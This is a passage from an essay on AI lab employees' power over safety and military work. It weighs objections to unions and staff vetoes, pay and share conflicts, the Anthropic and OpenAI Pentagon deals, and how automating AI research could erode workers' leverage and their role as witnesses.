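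One failure at one company is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and Anthropic's leaders did refuse the Pentagon's terms. But outsiders could not have known in advance which company would refuse, which is a good reason to want rules that bind every company.

### Objections to giving staff more power

AI lab employees are unelected and are not a cross-section of the public. Gilad Be'ery and Dmitry Epstein used European survey data from 2012 to 2020 to compare technology workers with other people. BFHU's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (2025) reports that developers were more open to change and less conservative, and that the industry's workers were mostly young, well-educated, affluent men. Lab employees also disagree with one another. One at DeepMind told Steinhorn that Americans in the field seemed to worry more about AI threatening humanity's survival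 than about military contracts.

A few executives, such as Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman, now make these decisions, and the public did not elect them either. Giving employees some influence would at least require more people to agree. This is a good argument for letting staff refuse work and report dangers, but a weaker one for letting them choose what a model may say about abortion or immigration, where their politics could matter a great deal.

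A more practical worry is that employees own shares, so a safety measure that delays a product may reduce the value of their savings. Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, told IT Brew that if you make seven figures you will "turn your head to a lot of things". OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares when they demanded Altman's return in 2023.

Some people do put their principles first, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but a check that depends on such sacrifices will not work very often. The conflict is probably milder at DeepMind, because one cancelled contract would barely affect Alphabet's share price. OpenAI's employees have much more of their wealth tied to a single lab.

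A lab that gives in to its staff may also lose the work to a less careful competitor. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept its models out of uses it opposed, but the military still got a powerful model from OpenAI on looser terms.

Workers can reduce this problem by organising across companies. After Donald Trump spoke of a database of Muslims during the 2016 campaign, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build one. Boag and colleagues report that Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others then made similar commitments, and that the administration did not pursue the idea. But the companies had no existing contract to give up, and the government may have dropped the plan for other reasons. Refusing classified AI work would cost them far more, and a boycott would fail if even one large supplier agreed to do the work.

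Staff influence over defence work raises a harder question about democracy, because voters cannot remove a group of engineers as they can a government that misuses its army. Belfield's paper treats staff as a "veto player", meaning that military AI projects could go ahead only if the government, the company's managers and its employees all agreed. Someone who thinks the country needs these weapons could reasonably find an employee veto alarming.

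A government's right to decide how it fights does not oblige any particular person to help. Giving individual employees a right to refuse military work would protect their choice without overriding the government's, because the company could still assign the work to a willing colleague and the government could still buy the product. A union that stopped the whole contract would be harder to defend on democratic grounds, especially if only two or three labs could supply what the military needed. However, the individual right would be a much weaker check on the company, because the work could still go ahead.

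Finally, a union might put its members' jobs and pay ahead of safety. It exists to represent them, and British law steers its bargaining towards pay and hours. For example, if a lab wanted to pause training for three months because a model had become hard to control, the union could oppose the pause to protect bonuses that depended on the launch date.

Unions sometimes bargain for people who aren't members. Boag and colleagues cite a teachers' strike in Los Angeles whose demands included green space for children and a legal defence fund for immigrant parents. But the employer, not the teachers, would have paid for those benefits. A better test would be whether lab employees would vote for a safety measure that reduced their own income. The union could make that vote easier by negotiating bonuses that did not depend on launch dates.

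### What happens if AI can do the research

The threat to strike or resign works only while a lab needs its staff. One engineer told Widder and colleagues that "this work doesn't get done without us". That may not stay true at a company trying to automate AI research.

AI systems already write most of the code at the leading labs. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed in July 2026, said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research as well. Contractors have felt the effects sooner, since the company that employed Google's raters was reportedly building a system to replace them.

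However, employees' bargaining power depends on whether the lab could keep going if they left, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of that. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and needs at least 80 of them to train its next model. If 60 go on strike, the work stops. If AI then takes over enough tasks that the lab needs only 30 researchers, the same strike fails because 40 are still working.

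Automation might also make a few employees more powerful. If the lab in this example needs 30 people but only ten understand its security systems, those ten could stop the work on their own. Turner's campaign relied on much the same idea in trying to persuade Jeff Dean to oppose the Pentagon deal. But managers can more easily win over a small group with money or promotion, and that group may not share the concerns of the colleagues who have lost their influence.

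So far, the labs act as if their best researchers are hard to replace. DeepMind is worried about losing people, OpenAI has made share awards, and companies are competing for Google's senior staff. These are signs of demand for top researchers, but they are little evidence of demand for junior engineers, whose work may be easier to automate and whose signatures a mass petition needs.

Automation could also make employees less useful as witnesses. If AI agents design an experiment, run it and summarise the results, fewer people will see the details that might have worried them. A company could keep full records and open them to staff and evaluators, but someone would still need the time and authority to read them.

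DeepMind's organisers want a union before managers can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable. The timing makes sense, because staff can use the bargaining power they have now to win promises that will still hold when they have less. If each person's contract included a right to refuse military work, that right would be easier to enforce than a general promise to the union, but it would protect only people who still had a job. If AI replaces most researchers, fewer employees will be there to warn outside evaluators and regulators, who will therefore need legal access to the lab's records.
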